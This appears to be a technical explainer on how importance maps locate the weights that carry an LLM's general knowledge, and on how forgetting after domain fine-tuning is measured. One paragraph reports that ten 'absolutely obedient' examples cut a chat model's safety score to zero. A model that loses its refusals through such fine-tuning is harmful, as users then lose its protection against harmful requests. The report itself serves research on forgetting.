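# Which layers and projection matrices hold an LLM's general knowledge: making and reading importance maps around domain fine-tuning

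## Transformer layers, projection matrices and importance maps

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, which adjusts billions of numbers called weights using a very large and varied body of writing. Domain fine-tuning continues the training on text or tasks from a single field, such as medicine. The model usually gets better in that field, but it may get worse at things it could do before, which researchers call forgetting.

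Anyone about to tune a model on medical text has to decide which weights to leave unchanged. One approach is to score how much the model's general performance depends on each weight matrix, then arrange the scores by layer in a table or heatmap, called an importance map. Several maps show the first layers as especially important, while other methods point to the middle layers.

The damage that such maps are meant to prevent varies widely. In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) tuned several openly documented models on one medical corpus. Apertus-70B's average on medical benchmarks rose from 47.2% to 53.8%, but its score fell from 43.3% to 32.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 64.7% to 41.0% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. After tuning on the same corpus, OLMo-2-32B's MMLU-Pro score rose from 41.7% to 45.6%, and its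 IFEval score barely changed. The team trained OLMo at half the learning rate, so the difference may not come from the models themselves. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an intermediate case, in which standard medical tuning lowered the average of three general benchmarks from 86.1 to 81.3.

Even for a single model, whether domain training appears to cause forgetting depends on the test. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, on German medical text. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 71.2% to 57.9%, while its accuracy on a broad knowledge exam rose from 64.1% to 65.9%. So "forgetting" is best used to mean only a fall in measured general performance after domain fine-tuning, whatever the cause. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), on tuning with industrial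 technical reports, adds that the training method alone does not predict how large the fall will be. General performance therefore has to be measured before and after fine-tuning.

### One token through a layer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a vector of, typically, a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer here means one transformer block, with an attention part and a feed-forward part (also known as the MLP). Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, and the running total for each token is the residual stream. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, write the update in layer $l$ as

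$$a^{(l)} = \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{LN}(r^{(l-1)})\big), \qquad f^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(r^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)})\big), \qquad r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}$$

where $r$ is the residual stream and LN, layer normalisation, rescales the vector before each part uses it.

Take the text "The capital of France is" and follow the last token. Its vector starts out with information about the word "is" and nothing about France. Anything about France has to come from another position, and attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. Write $x_i$ for the normalised vector at position $i$. Three matrices act on these vectors:

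$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The dot product of the query at "is" with the key at each position so far gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output matrix then writes a weighted mix of the values back into the stream at "is":

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} s_{ij}\, v_j$$

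with $d_k$ the length of a key. If the weight on "France" is large, the value vector from "France" dominates the mix. Queries and keys, in short, decide where to look, and values decide what gets copied. Real layers run many of these heads side by side, each with its own slice of the matrices, and add up their outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that where a head looks and what it copies are separable, and that the copying depends only on the product $W_O W_V$.

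The feed-forward part works on each position by itself. With $y_i$ for the normalised vector after attention has added its share,

$$f_i = W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\, y_i) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\, y_i)\big)$$

The gate and up matrices map the vector to a larger width, $\phi$ is a smooth nonlinear function, and $\odot$ multiplies the two results entry by entry, which lets the gate pass on or suppress each entry. The down matrix then maps the product back to the width of the residual stream. By now the vector at "is" contains some information about France, and this is one place where the model could combine "capital" and "France" to make "Paris" a more likely next word.

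Over all $L$ layers the additions unroll into a plain sum:

$$r^{(L)} = r^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big(a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}\big)$$

One last matrix converts $r^{(L)}$ into a score for every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer writes to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. In a 28-layer model, a change to layer 1 therefore alters the input of the other 27 layers, whereas a change to layer 28 alters only the final sum. An early layer can score high on an importance map simply because so many layers come after it.

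### Grouped-query attention

In the older design, every head has its own queries, keys and values, and the query and value matrices are the same size. *GQA*, by Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, introduced grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. The aim is mostly to save memory, because a model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and fewer key-value heads leave less to store. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), nearly all modern open models use grouped-query attention.

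In the standard form given in *HydraHead* (2026), a layer with $H$ query heads, $G$ key-value heads and a residual stream of width $d$ has a query matrix of $d \times d$ entries and key and value matrices of $d \times dG/H$ each. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for images and text, has a width of 3,584, with 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads of 128 dimensions each (*Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads*, 2025). Its query matrix therefore has 3,584 × 3,584 entries, about 12.8 million, and its value matrix has 3,584 × 512, about 1.8 million, which is a seventh as many. The ratio is a quarter in a model built on LLaMA3-8B, because 32 query heads share 8 key-value heads (*Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, 2025).

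Differences in matrix size are easy to overlook when comparing columns of a map, because most maps reduce each matrix to one number. Suppose every weight in the Qwen layer had the same score. A sum would then make the query matrix look seven times as important as the value matrix, a norm (the square root of the sum of squares) would make it look about 2.6 times as important, and an average would show no difference. Sharing tends to have the opposite effect, since each value head serves seven query heads and its individual weights therefore contribute to more of the layer's computation. Without knowing which summary a map uses, a reader cannot tell how much of a gap between columns comes from size.

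### LoRA and perplexity

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, the cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed, freezes a pretrained matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. This $r$ is unrelated to the residual stream. The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale. Training starts with random entries in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the model is unchanged at first. At rank 8, the Qwen query matrix above needs 57,344 trained parameters instead of 12.8 million, and the value matrix needs 32,768 instead of 1.8 million.

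LoRA can adapt any weight matrix, but Hu and colleagues limited their study to the attention projections and froze the feed-forward matrices, for simplicity and to save parameters. In one of their GPT-3 setups, they adapted only the query and value matrices. A map of what happens inside such adapters will have only query and value columns.

Freezing $W_0$ does not protect the model's earlier abilities, because the layer now computes with $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, which can behave quite differently from $W_0$. *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for plain LoRA applied to LLaMA-3.2-3B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 18.5% to 53.7%, while perplexity on the Pile, a large mixed corpus used to represent general text, rose from 4.94 to 5.04.

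Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ the number of tokens. Lower is better. A perplexity of 4.94 means the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among five equally likely tokens, and the rise to 5.04 is an increase of 2%. That sounds mild, and perhaps it was. When Song and colleagues tuned the same model on PiQA, a dataset about everyday physical reasoning, its accuracy there hardly changed (48.5% to 48.8%) and yet its perplexity on the Pile reached 5.43, a rise of about 10%. Forgetting is evidently not a price that a model pays in proportion to what it learns. Perplexity is also an average over every token, commonplace ones included, so a sharp loss in one skill, like the drop in mathematics that Doll and colleagues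 measured, could leave only a faint trace in it.

### A small map

The numbers in this map are invented. It covers a model of four layers and shows two matrices from each.

| Layer (invented data) | Query matrix | Value matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Each cell holds one importance score for one whole matrix. The 0.9 means that, by the chosen score, general performance depends more on the value matrix of layer 1 than on any other matrix in the table. It does not mean that the matrix holds 90% of anything, and it is not comparable with a 0.9 from a map that uses another score. The table leaves out the feed-forward matrices, so it gives no grounds for calling them unimportant. The map that Song and colleagues published has the same two columns and a similar pattern, in which the value matrices of the first four layers and the last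 layer stand out.

A cell can also mislead because its score may partly reflect how scale is divided between neighbouring matrices. Copying depends only on the product $W_O W_V$, so if every entry of a value matrix were doubled and every entry of the matching output matrix halved, the model would produce exactly the same text. A score that uses the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) would still change, because each value weight would have half the effect per unit of movement.

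Maps also differ in when they are made. A map made before domain tuning shows which weights the pretrained model's performance on general text depends on. A map made after domain tuning shows which weights changed, usually by the size of the difference $W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$. With LoRA, this difference is exactly $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ for matrices with an adapter and, by construction, zero for the rest.

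The two maps can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose medical tuning moved the query matrix of layer 3 furthest in the invented model and scarcely changed the value matrix of layer 1. The second map would then peak at the cell where the first has its minimum. This would be about the best possible outcome, because tuning would have most changed weights that the model hardly uses for general text. Damage depends on how sensitive a weight is, how far it moves and in which direction, so neither map alone predicts it. Only the first map exists before tuning, when someone has to choose what to freeze.

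### Needed, risky to change, or a store of knowledge

Discussions of importance maps often conflate three claims about a part of the model: that the model needs it for general performance, that changing it causes forgetting, and that it stores knowledge. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true without the others.

A model's general performance depends on attention. Without it, each position has only its own token to go on, so the model can do no better than guess which word tends to follow the current one. Yet Zhu and colleagues found that training attention can be nearly harmless. They taught LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, five new skills in sequence and tracked eight benchmarks that had no part in the training. The average on those benchmarks fell by 0.6 points when they updated only the attention projections, and by 15.7 when they updated only the feed-forward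 matrices. The contrast was weaker in a second model, LLaVA-NeXT, where attention tuning lowered the average by 7.7 points and feed-forward tuning by 16.3. Removing a matrix destroys everything it does, whereas fine-tuning shifts it in directions that depend on the new data, so there is no general reason for the two to do equal harm. An importance map made before fine-tuning measures how much the model depends on each matrix. The person with the medical corpus needs to know what changing a matrix will do, and only a tuning run can check whether the map predicts that.

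Inferring where knowledge is stored from what a model forgets is even less secure. After feed-forward tuning on a counting task, the model of Zhu and colleagues began to caption pictures with lines such as "There are 2 photos in the photo". It still recognised the objects, but it had become biased towards answers containing numbers. It recovered part of the performance it had lost on other tasks when the team then trained it on a different skill, without rehearsing the old material. Knowledge that further unrelated training can bring back was probably never erased. The medical model of Doll and colleagues also regained its mathematics score, at 72.2%, once they merged it with the original model, but this is weaker evidence because merging puts some of the original weights back.

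A matrix can also be necessary for recalling a fact without storing it. In the example about France, the value matrix of some early layer may carry the information from "France" to "is". Deleting that matrix would then stop the model from answering "Paris", even if the weights that link the country to its capital are intact several layers later.

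## Choosing the data and tests that stand for general knowledge

Nobody can measure how much general performance depends on a matrix without first picking some text or questions to measure it on. This material is the probe, and every cell of an importance map is relative to it. Most scores start from the average loss on a probe $D$,

$$\mathcal{L}_D(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \ell(\theta; x)$$

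where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\ell$ for the loss on one item, and estimate how far $\mathcal{L}_D$ would rise if some part of $\theta$ changed or disappeared. A matrix that matters only for Portuguese will score close to zero if $D$ contains no Portuguese, however good the model's Portuguese is.

The proportion of each kind of material in a probe also affects which layers look important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that arithmetic makes up 1% of a probe. Removing layer A raises the loss by 2.0 on arithmetic and by 0.01 on everything else, while removing layer B raises it by 0.05 on all the material. Over the whole probe, A scores about 0.03 and B scores 0.05, so B looks more important, although the model can hardly add without A. On a probe of pure arithmetic, A would score forty times as high as B.

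### Web text, built corpora and exams

Raw web text, such as the Pile, which Song and colleagues used to track forgetting, resembles a model's pretraining data and needs no answer key. However, every token counts towards the loss, and most tokens are easy to predict. In a passage about the heart, predicting "atrium" after "Oxygen-poor blood enters the right" requires some knowledge of anatomy, but predicting the next "the" or "of" requires only familiarity with English. The loss on web text therefore mostly reflects fluency, with a small contribution from facts and reasoning.

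A corpus built for the purpose could raise that weight. *ADEPT* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses an importance map to decide which layers to copy and train on medical or mathematical text. The team made the map with what they call a General Competence Detection Corpus, meant to cover world knowledge and instruction-following in English and Chinese. It consists of only 580 multiple-choice questions, 285 from the development set of MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and 295 from CMMLU, its Chinese counterpart. For the gradient-based scores, the team counted the loss only on the correct answer letter, so that the wording of the prompts would not affect the result. For a question about when a certain algebraic ring is a field, for example, only the model's probability for "B" enters the score.

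This corpus is an exam, so answering it takes far more factual knowledge and reasoning than predicting web text does, in a mix that varies by subject. It also takes skill with the answer format. The ability to turn a conclusion into a letter helps with all 580 questions, while a particular theorem helps with only one or two. Because the scores are averaged over questions, weights that handle the format may well rank above weights that hold any single fact.

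Zhang and colleagues also used MMLU and CMMLU test questions to judge how much general ability survived training, so their map may have protected little more than skill at multiple-choice questions. To build a map without exam questions, they used 1,000 texts from FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for educational value, and its Chinese version, and counted every token. The results are evidence against that concern. After medical training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 62.80% on MMLU with the exam-based map and 62.85% with the web-based one. LLaMA3-8B did worse with the web-based map on CMB, a Chinese medical exam, scoring 51.32% instead of 54.65%. But these are scores of trained models, and they don't show how similar the maps were. ADEPT uses its map only to pick a few layers and to set learning rates inside the copies, so quite different maps could lead to much the same training.

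If the pretraining data is secret, the model itself could generate the probe data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that language models can generate samples that approximate their pretraining data, though it discusses mixing them into later training. The samples would need checking. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) had a model regenerate its old training questions, and fewer than a fifth of the results passed their filters for format, duplicates and agreement with the real data.

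### Loss, perplexity, accuracy and divergence

Loss and perplexity provide the same information, and they are convenient for scoring single matrices because they respond to small changes. However, a higher loss on old text does not necessarily mean that the model has lost knowledge.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, showed this with an artificial grammar in which each symbol has six equivalent spellings at the level below. They pretrained small transformers on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six. Loss on sequences written in the dropped spellings soon rose because the models had learned to give those spellings low probability. But when the dropped spellings appeared only in the context and the continuation used the kept ones, the loss stayed near its optimum for far longer,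 so the models could still use the dropped spellings as context after they had stopped predicting them. A model tuned on clinical notes might likewise show a higher loss on newspaper prose simply because it has shifted its predictions toward clinical notes.

Accuracy is closer to what users care about, but it is coarse. If the probability of the right option falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and the other three get 0.2 each, accuracy does not change, while the loss on that question rises from 0.11 to 0.92. Accuracy also depends on how the tester collects answers. Zhang and colleagues took whichever option had the lowest perplexity, so a model could not fail by answering in the wrong form. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, required a written answer in a fixed format. In some of their tests, models specialised for programming answered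 a plain question and then continued into code, which made the answer hard to extract. A strict marker would count that as lost knowledge. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

Average accuracy can also stay level while the model gets different questions right. Harmon and colleagues argue that recalling one American president does not make up for forgetting another, so they compare answers to the same questions before and after training, and count separately those that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right.

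The remaining measure compares the tuned model's outputs with the original's. A common form is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p) = \sum_{w} p_0(w) \log \frac{p_0(w)}{p(w)}$$

where $p_0(w)$ and $p(w)$ are the probabilities that the original and the tuned model give to the next token $w$. It works on any text without an answer key, but it treats the original model as correct, mistakes included, so an improvement counts as damage. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler version, counting a token as shifted if the tuned model chose it and the original had not ranked it in its top three. On MMLU text, ordinary medical training shifted 5.61% of tokens and ADEPT 2.18%. Many of ADEPT's shifted tokens were words like "diagnosis" and "therapy", where a medical model presumably ought to differ. Nor is a low average reassuring, because one changed digit can ruin a long calculation.

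### Chance level

On a test with four options, guessing earns 25%. A fall from 30% to 25% looks like the same modest loss as a fall from 80% to 75%, but it is a fall to guessing from a score barely above it. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. If it knows a share $s$ of the answers, its accuracy is $a = s + (1-s)/k$, and therefore

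$$s = \frac{k a - 1}{k - 1}$$

When the first model's accuracy drops from 30% to 25%, its score corrected for guessing falls from 6.7% to zero, so it loses all of the little knowledge it showed on this test. The other model's corrected score falls from 73.3% to 66.7%, so it keeps about 91% of its knowledge.

Accuracy has a floor, which limits how much damage an importance map can show. If the intact model scores 30%, removing a layer can lower its score by only about five points, whether the removal wipes out a few facts or leaves the model unable to form a sentence. Loss would distinguish the two cases because it keeps rising in the second. Small probes also add noise. With 285 questions, a score of 30% has a standard error of 2.7 points, so a five-point drop could be noise.

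Guessing can also make a model appear to forget answers in question-by-question comparisons. A model that guesses at random on two separate occasions will go from right to wrong on an average of 18.75% of four-option questions, even though its knowledge hasn't changed. Harmon and colleagues subtract the expected number of these changes. However, their correction assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer guesses evenly among all four options. A model that can always rule out two options and then guesses will score 50%, which the formula will treat as knowing a third of the answers.

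### Erased and hidden knowledge

A benchmark score drops whether fine-tuning erases knowledge or hides it. Knowledge is erased if the weights no longer contain what is needed to produce it, and hidden if they still do but the usual questions fail to bring it out.

To tell them apart, Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of them, then trained it to answer questions about people in that group, which required a new format but no new facts. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of that stage's 62,500 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

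The team then took saved copies of the model from throughout this last stage, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the untrained half recovered to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the copy from the end. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help to guess another's, so the retraining cannot have supplied the answers, which must have been in the weights already. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a given kind of question.

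Their experiment on safety training is less convincing. Ten examples that recast LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as an absolutely obedient assistant cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. But the score measures only how often the model resists harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also score well.

The early damage seemed to involve the bottom layers, so the team tried freezing them along with the input embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. They compared this with elastic weight consolidation, which uses Fisher information to estimate which weights are important and keeps those near their old values, and with replay, which mixes old questions into the new training data.

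| Training on the new people | Accuracy on old questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation, better of two settings | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Bottom 7 layers frozen, stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

Freezing the bottom layers clearly helped, though much less than replay. The retraining test had already shown that nearly all the facts survive ordinary fine-tuning, so freezing must have mostly preserved access to them. Its benefit therefore doesn't show that the bottom layers store the facts. A map that peaks in the first layers could also reflect access to facts rather than where they are stored.

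The effect of freezing layers also depended on the test and the number of layers frozen. When Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on eight varied tasks in a row, freezing the bottom three layers raised the average score from 47.4 to 53.2. When they trained the same model on ten successive batches of new facts, freezing three layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 53.8%, and freezing six lowered it to 51.5%. Freezing one layer, and only after the first batch, raised it to 70.9%.

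Hidden knowledge does not last indefinitely. In the grammar experiment of Luo and colleagues, the models almost stopped producing the dropped spellings early on, but their internal representations of those spellings stayed nearly intact for orders of magnitude more steps before decaying. The number of steps to suppression scaled as $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the number to decay scaled as $1/\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time to suppression and quadruples the time to decay. These scalings match how weights move under Adam, the usual optimiser, which changes each weight by roughly $\eta$ per step. Steps in the same direction move a weight about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps, whereas random steps partly cancel and move it only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$, so covering a fixed distance takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$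 in the second.

The same team found a similar sequence in a small model pretrained on English and French and then tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French, and its internal handling of French deteriorated only afterwards. Until that deterioration, it recovered French immediately when French text returned to the training data, but later it relearned far less readily. When a model keeps an ability but stops showing it, part of the cause may be a simple bias towards the new answers, as Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*.

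### Checking whether knowledge is still there

The easiest check is to change the prompt, such as by adding a few solved examples or accepting free-form answers. If the score recovers, the model still had the knowledge. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because another prompt might have worked.

Brief retraining on a few old examples is stronger evidence, provided the test uses different questions whose answers the training examples don't reveal. Retraining can also teach the model new things, so it needs a control. Doing the same short retraining with questions the original model never got right shows how much of the gain is new learning.

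Researchers can also train a simple linear classifier to read the answer from the residual stream instead of relying on the model's outputs. This classifier is also called a probe, which is easy to confuse with probe data. Luo and colleagues used one to confirm when the representations decayed. A successful classifier shows that the information is present, but not that the model can still use it. The result is most informative when compared with that of an identical classifier trained on the original model.

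### A minimum set of measures

Anyone making an importance map before domain tuning should use at least one factual measure, one reasoning measure and one plain-text measure, and report each separately. Exam questions work as the factual measure, with the chance level reported beside the score. They should exclude the target domain. MMLU, for example, includes medical subjects, so medical tuning can raise a score meant to measure general knowledge. Grade-school mathematics problems with written numerical answers suit the reasoning measure, because guessing rarely gives the right answer. For the plain-text measure, loss on a held-out sample of general web text is enough.

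Averaging the three measures would hide the differences between them that the map is meant to show. In the German medical model of Doll and colleagues, for instance, the gain in broad knowledge would have masked part of the loss in mathematics. It is therefore worth drawing a separate map for each measure, and keeping the items used for scoring apart from those used to test the tuned model. If the first layers stand out on web text but not on the factual questions, the web-text map probably shows what the model needs for fluent prose.

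## Scoring weights from gradients

The most direct way to score a weight is to set it to zero, run the probe again and record how much the loss rises. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) defines importance this way, but squares the change in loss. This requires a separate run for every weight, and even a small language model has billions of weights. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slope of the loss for all the weights in a single pass. Most importance scores use these slopes to estimate how much the loss would change if each weight were set to zero.

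Fine-tuning usually moves weights by small amounts instead of setting them to zero. The Taylor expansion covers both cases. It predicts the loss after a change $\delta$ from the slope and curvature at the current weights:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight $i$, and $H_{ij}$ is an entry of the Hessian matrix, which holds the loss's second derivatives. The diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ measures how sharply the loss curves when only weight $i$ changes.

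### A model with two weights

Take a model with only two weights and the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(w_1, w_2) = 2(w_1 - 1)^2 + 0.5(w_2 - 3)^2$$

Training has brought the weights to the minimum at (1, 3), where the loss is zero. The curvature is 4 for $w_1$ and 1 for $w_2$, so $w_1$ matters more for small changes. Moving it by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02, compared with 0.005 for $w_2$. But removing $w_2$ does more damage than removing $w_1$, because $w_2$ is three times as far from zero. Setting $w_2$ to zero raises the loss by 4.5, compared with 2 for $w_1$.

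Both rankings are correct, but the first is better for choosing which weight to freeze during fine-tuning, and the second for choosing which weight to delete.

### Weight size

The score that takes the least compute is the absolute value of the weight, which is 1 for $w_1$ and 3 for $w_2$. It uses no data or gradients, so it gives the same map for every probe and cannot separate general knowledge from anything else.

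Size happens to put the two weights in the right order for removal. If the 2 in the loss were a 10, zeroing $w_1$ would raise the loss by 10 and zeroing $w_2$ would still raise it by 4.5, but the sizes would not change, so ranking by size would give the wrong order. Molchanov and colleagues studied pruning, which deletes parts of a network to make it smaller, and found a significant gap between choices based on weight size and the best choices in practice.

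### Weight times gradient

Setting weight $i$ to zero means a change of $\delta_i = -w_i$. The Taylor expansion then gives

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_i \approx -g_i w_i + \tfrac{1}{2} H_{ii} w_i^2$$

The first-order Taylor score keeps only the first term of the expansion, usually as $|g_i w_i|$ or $(g_i w_i)^2$. It takes one forward and one backward pass over the probe. Unlike most gradient scores, it stays the same when one of two paired matrices is doubled and the other halved, because each gradient scales inversely with its weight.

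At the minimum of the two-weight loss, both slopes are zero, so both scores are zero. Removing either weight would still raise the loss, and the increase comes entirely from the second-order term, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\cdot 1^2 = 2$ for one weight and $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1\cdot 3^2 = 4.5$ for the other. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) uses this term as a separate score, "Hessian importance", and approximates it from gradients because a full Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights.

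*MoreauPruner* (2024) gives the usual defence of the first-order score for language models, which is that the probe comes from outside the training data, so its slopes are not zero. The slopes are indeed not zero, but they may mostly reflect the mismatch between the probe and the training data. Suppose the probe's loss has its minimum at (0.9, 3.1) instead of (1, 3), with the same curvatures. At the trained weights, the slopes are 0.4 and −0.1, and the absolute scores are 0.4 for $w_1$ and 0.3 for $w_2$. Removing $w_1$ would add 1.6 to the loss, and removing $w_2$ would add 4.8. The score therefore ranks the two weights in the wrong order, and with its sign restored it predicts that removing $w_1$ would lower the loss.

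Even so, on image classifiers, Molchanov and colleagues measured a correlation above 93% between their scores and a reliable estimate of the true effect of removal on the loss. One reason may be that they squared $g_i w_i$ for each small batch of images before averaging. At a minimum, the gradients from different batches average to zero, but their squares do not. The averaged squares measure how much the gradients vary between batches, which the paper connects to Fisher information.

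The sign of the score matters too. For the matrix-by-matrix part of their map, Zhang and colleagues multiply each weight by its gradient and average the signed products over the matrix. They take a higher average to mean that the matrix is more critical. But to first order, removing a weight $w_i$ with gradient $g_i$ changes the loss by $-g_i w_i$, so removing a weight with a large positive $g_i w_i$ would lower the loss. The published formula has no absolute value, although the code may take one.

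### Fisher information and elastic weight consolidation

The Fisher information of a weight is an average of squared slopes:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

To estimate it for a language model, we take a context $x$ from the probe and draw a next token $y$ from the model's own probabilities. We then square the slope of that token's log-probability with respect to the weight, and average the result over many draws.

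The two-weight loss has Fisher scores only if it comes from a probabilistic model. Suppose the model predicts one measurement, $y_1$, as $2w_1$ and another, $y_2$, as $w_2$, each with random error of variance 1. If the measurements average 2 and 3, the expected negative log-probability is the loss above plus a constant. The slope of the log-probability with respect to $w_1$ is $2(y_1 - 2w_1)$, and its square averages 4. The squared slope for $w_2$ averages 1. The Fisher scores therefore equal the curvatures, 4 and 1, although the average slopes are zero.

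Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, made this score the basis of elastic weight consolidation. After the old task, they store the weights $\theta^*$ and their Fisher scores. While training on the new task, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiffer where the Fisher score is higher, and $\lambda$ sets the overall stiffness. In the two-weight model with $\lambda = 1$, the penalty equals the old loss, so the model would learn the new task as if it were still training on the old one too.

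Real losses are not quadratic, and the diagonal scores ignore interactions between weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding noise to the weights of a network trained on an Atari game. The network withstood noise better when they put less of it on weights with high Fisher scores than when they spread it evenly. They then restricted the noise to changes that, according to the Fisher estimate, should have had no effect. These did as much damage as the noise shaped by the scores. High scores were therefore informative, but a score near zero did not mean a weight was safe to change, and the same caution applies to the pale cells of a map.

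Fisher scores also depend on the input. In another test, the team trained a network on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels differently for each task. When they scrambled nearly the whole image, the scores for two tasks overlapped little in the early layers and more near the output, where the tasks shared ten labels. So a pattern found in the early layers with one kind of input may not hold for another.

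### The true Fisher and the empirical Fisher

Most implementations do not draw $y$ from the model. They use the label in the data, which for text is the token that actually came next:

$$\hat{F}_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

This is the empirical Fisher, and *Fishers for Free?* (2025) describes its diagonal as the standard choice in many applications. For example, *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) computes the diagonal on MMLU questions to protect a whole language model with elastic weight consolidation.

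The empirical Fisher and the true Fisher can differ greatly. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. The slope with respect to that answer's logit (its score before the softmax) is 0.01, so the square used in the empirical Fisher is 0.0001. The true Fisher uses answers drawn from the model's own predictions. One draw in a hundred is a different answer, with a slope of −0.99, so the average square is 0.0099, or 99 times as large. The two agree if the model gets one in a hundred such questions wrong. If the probe contains only questions the model has memorised, the empirical Fisher is far too small.

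Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, identify this shrinkage as a main weakness of elastic weight consolidation. They derive it for the last layer of a classifier, whose gradients feed into those of all earlier layers. To counter it, they reverse the sign of every logit while computing the scores, which improved results in image classification and in tuning models on images and text.

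Sampling answers from the model only partly solves the problem. In this example, the true Fisher would be 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5, about 25 times its value at 0.99. That difference is right for tiny parameter changes, which won't overturn a confident answer, but fine-tuning may make larger ones. Both versions give most weight to questions on which the model is unsure, and the empirical version also weights confident mistakes heavily. A Fisher map made from an exam may therefore depend least on the facts the model knows best.

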